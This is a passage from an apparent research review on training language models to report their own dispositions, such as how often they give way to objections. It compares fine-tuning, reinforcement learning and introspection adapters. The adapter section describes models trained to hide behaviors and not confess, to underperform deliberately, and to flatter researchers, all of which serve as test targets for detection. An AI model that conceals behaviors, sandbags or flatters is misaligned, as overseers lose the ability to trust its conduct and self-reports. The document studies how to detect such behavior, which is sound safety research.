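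In an invented example, a model gives way to 30% of objections. Training it to report 30% lowers its actual rate to 24%, so the report is 6 points too high. In the second round, the researcher trains the original model to report 24%, and its actual rate comes out at 22.8%. The error is now 1.2 points, and after a third round it is 0.24. The error shrinks because changing the reported rate by one point changes the behavior by only a fifth of a point. If it changed the behavior by more than one point, the error would grow with each round. If training also shifted behavior at random, the error could never fall much below the size of those shifts.

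Blandfort and Pawar ran a single round, so it is unknown whether real models converge. Each further round would need a full new set of measurements.

### Reinforcement learning with fixed labels

Zeng and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning. They took questions from roughly 100 public datasets and had another model propose edits to each prompt that might change the answer. The model being trained answered the original and edited prompts, and the label recorded whether its answer changed. It then learned to predict whether an edit would change its answer, with a reward of 1 point for a correct prediction and half a point for a valid format.

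This way of collecting examples can produce false labels because when an edit fails to change the answer, the other model revises it and tries again. If a useless edit appears to change the answer 10% of the time by chance, at least one of five such edits will appear to work 41% of the time, and it will enter the training data as a real effect. A researcher could remove most such cases by sampling the answer again before accepting the label.

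Training slightly raised the average skill on the nine benchmark tasks in all three models tested. Qwen3-8B went from 0.108 to 0.120 when trained on all the tasks together. Llama-3.1-8B went from −0.007 to 0.070 at its best checkpoint when trained on one task, estimating how likely an edit is to change its answer. Part of the gain came from learning to write answers that the scoring program could read. Zeng and colleagues attribute 88% of the improvement in Qwen3-8B, 45% in Llama and 38% in GPT-OSS-20B to better predictions.

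Supervised fine-tuning did worse, lowering Llama's average skill from −0.007 to −0.069, because the model often wrote gibberish when a question's format differed from the training examples. Fine-tuning on a record of behavior can therefore damage other self-reports, and a researcher who tests only the trained question would miss the damage.

For most tasks, the researchers computed the labels once, from the model before training. They reasoned that training changes the model too little to make the labels wrong, and tested this by periodically recomputing some labels from the current model. In supervised fine-tuning, recomputing made little difference for the best-performing format. The AUC for predicting which edits change the answer was 0.731 with fixed labels and 0.718 to 0.725 with recomputed ones.

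The researchers conclude that recomputing the labels has no benefit, which fits these results. In reinforcement learning, however, recomputing lowered the AUC from 0.700 with fixed labels to between 0.506 and 0.665 across six runs, where 0.5 is guessing. Recomputing more labels at a time made the result worse.

The questions in this test apparently kept the labels from the untrained model, so a model that had learned to describe its new behavior would lose points. The test therefore doesn't show that a model learns better from a description of its behavior before training. The full benchmark is fairer because it measures each trained model's behavior afresh. On that benchmark, a run with recomputed labels scored 0.039, and two runs with fixed labels scored 0.037 and 0.070. These results suggest that fixed labels are good enough for small changes to a model, but they don't cover training that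 changes behavior as much as it did in Llama-3.3-70B.

Zeng and colleagues also had trained models predict each other. For the task of estimating how likely an edit is to change the answer, the skill scores for one pair were:

| Model that answers | Predicting Qwen3-8B | Predicting GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.067 | 0.125 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. The advantage averaged 0.05, and neither model's general ability can explain it, because each model predicted both itself and the other. But the pattern did not hold for Llama and Qwen, where the trained Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether the behavior is its own, and they don't claim that training gave the models privileged access.

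### Adapters trained on known behaviors

A different design does not change the model's behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 682 copies of a model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, each to have a known behavior, such as playing down fire risks or adding spelling mistakes when asked to correct them. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off, to make the copies describe their own behaviors. A further round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. The same adapter can then be attached to a new copy to ask what that copy has learned.

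The adapter worked on models unlike those it was trained on. One benchmark contains 56 models with hidden behaviors, most of which developers would want to know about, and all the models were trained not to confess. On this benchmark, an automated investigator identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

For native dispositions, the adapter's main advantage is that the researcher can switch it off. Training it doesn't change the behavior of the model that users talk to. The drawback is that the model answering the questions is not quite the same as the model whose behavior it reports.

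Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter could report behaviors the model had before the adapter was trained. They started from a model with one of two hidden behaviors, such as giving uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They then trained an adapter on copies of that model to which they had added other behaviors, and the training never identified the original one. The adapter reported the original behavior in 8% to 10% of answers. When the researchers added the same behaviors after training the adapter, it reported them in 22% to 26% of answers. Without an adapter, the models never reported them.

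This is the closest any of these studies comes to a check with a known answer. The behavior is already part of the model the adapter is added to, as a native disposition would be, but the researchers know what it is because it was deliberately trained in. It is still not native, and that deliberate training may make it easier to detect than a general tendency to give way.

False reports are the bigger obstacle. When the researchers attached the adapter to the original Llama, many of the behaviors it described came from its own training examples, and Llama didn't have them. In another test, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of its answers about models that did underperform deliberately, and in 15.8% of its answers about similar models that didn't. Adding copies with harmless behaviors to the training examples lowered the rate at which adapters reported certain harmful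 behaviors from 40.5% to 25.6%.

An adapter's description is therefore a hypothesis about a native disposition, and researchers still need to check it by measuring the behavior. Suppose an adapter describes a model as giving way easily. A researcher could measure how often each of ten models derived from the same original model gives way, then see whether the adapter produces that description more often for the models that give way more. The adapters of Shenoy and colleagues produce descriptions, not percentages, so this would test whether the reports rank the models correctly but not whether a reported rate is accurate.

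### Measure, train, measure again

A researcher who wants to train a model to report a native disposition, and to know whether it worked, can follow four steps.

1. **Measure the behavior.** Set aside some conditions that the training will never use. Measure everything twice with separate replies, to learn how much the rates vary when the model hasn't changed.
2. **Train the reports.** Where possible, train on instilled dispositions with exact labels and keep the native ones for testing. If the labels have to come from measured behavior, use many prompts and more than one format. Train a second copy on the same labels in shuffled order, which shows how much fine-tuning changes the behavior even when the labels carry no information about each condition.
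3. **Measure the behavior again.** Use the trained model and the same elicitation as before. Compare the change with the difference between the two measurements from the first step. With 50 questions per subject and rates near 12%, two measurements of an unchanged model differ by about 5 points on average, so an apparent shift of that size may be nothing but noise.
4. **Score the reports against the new behavior.** Use only the conditions set aside at the start. Score the old behavior as well, together with the generic question and the average of other models, measured against the trained model's new rates.

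Suppose that before training, a model gave way to 30% of objections in law, 10% in chemistry and 20% in history. After training, it reports those same figures, but its measured rates are now 18%, 12% and 24%. The reports match the old rates exactly, but compared with the new rates, their average error is 6 percentage points, their correlation is 0.5, and they identify law as the worst subject when it is now history.
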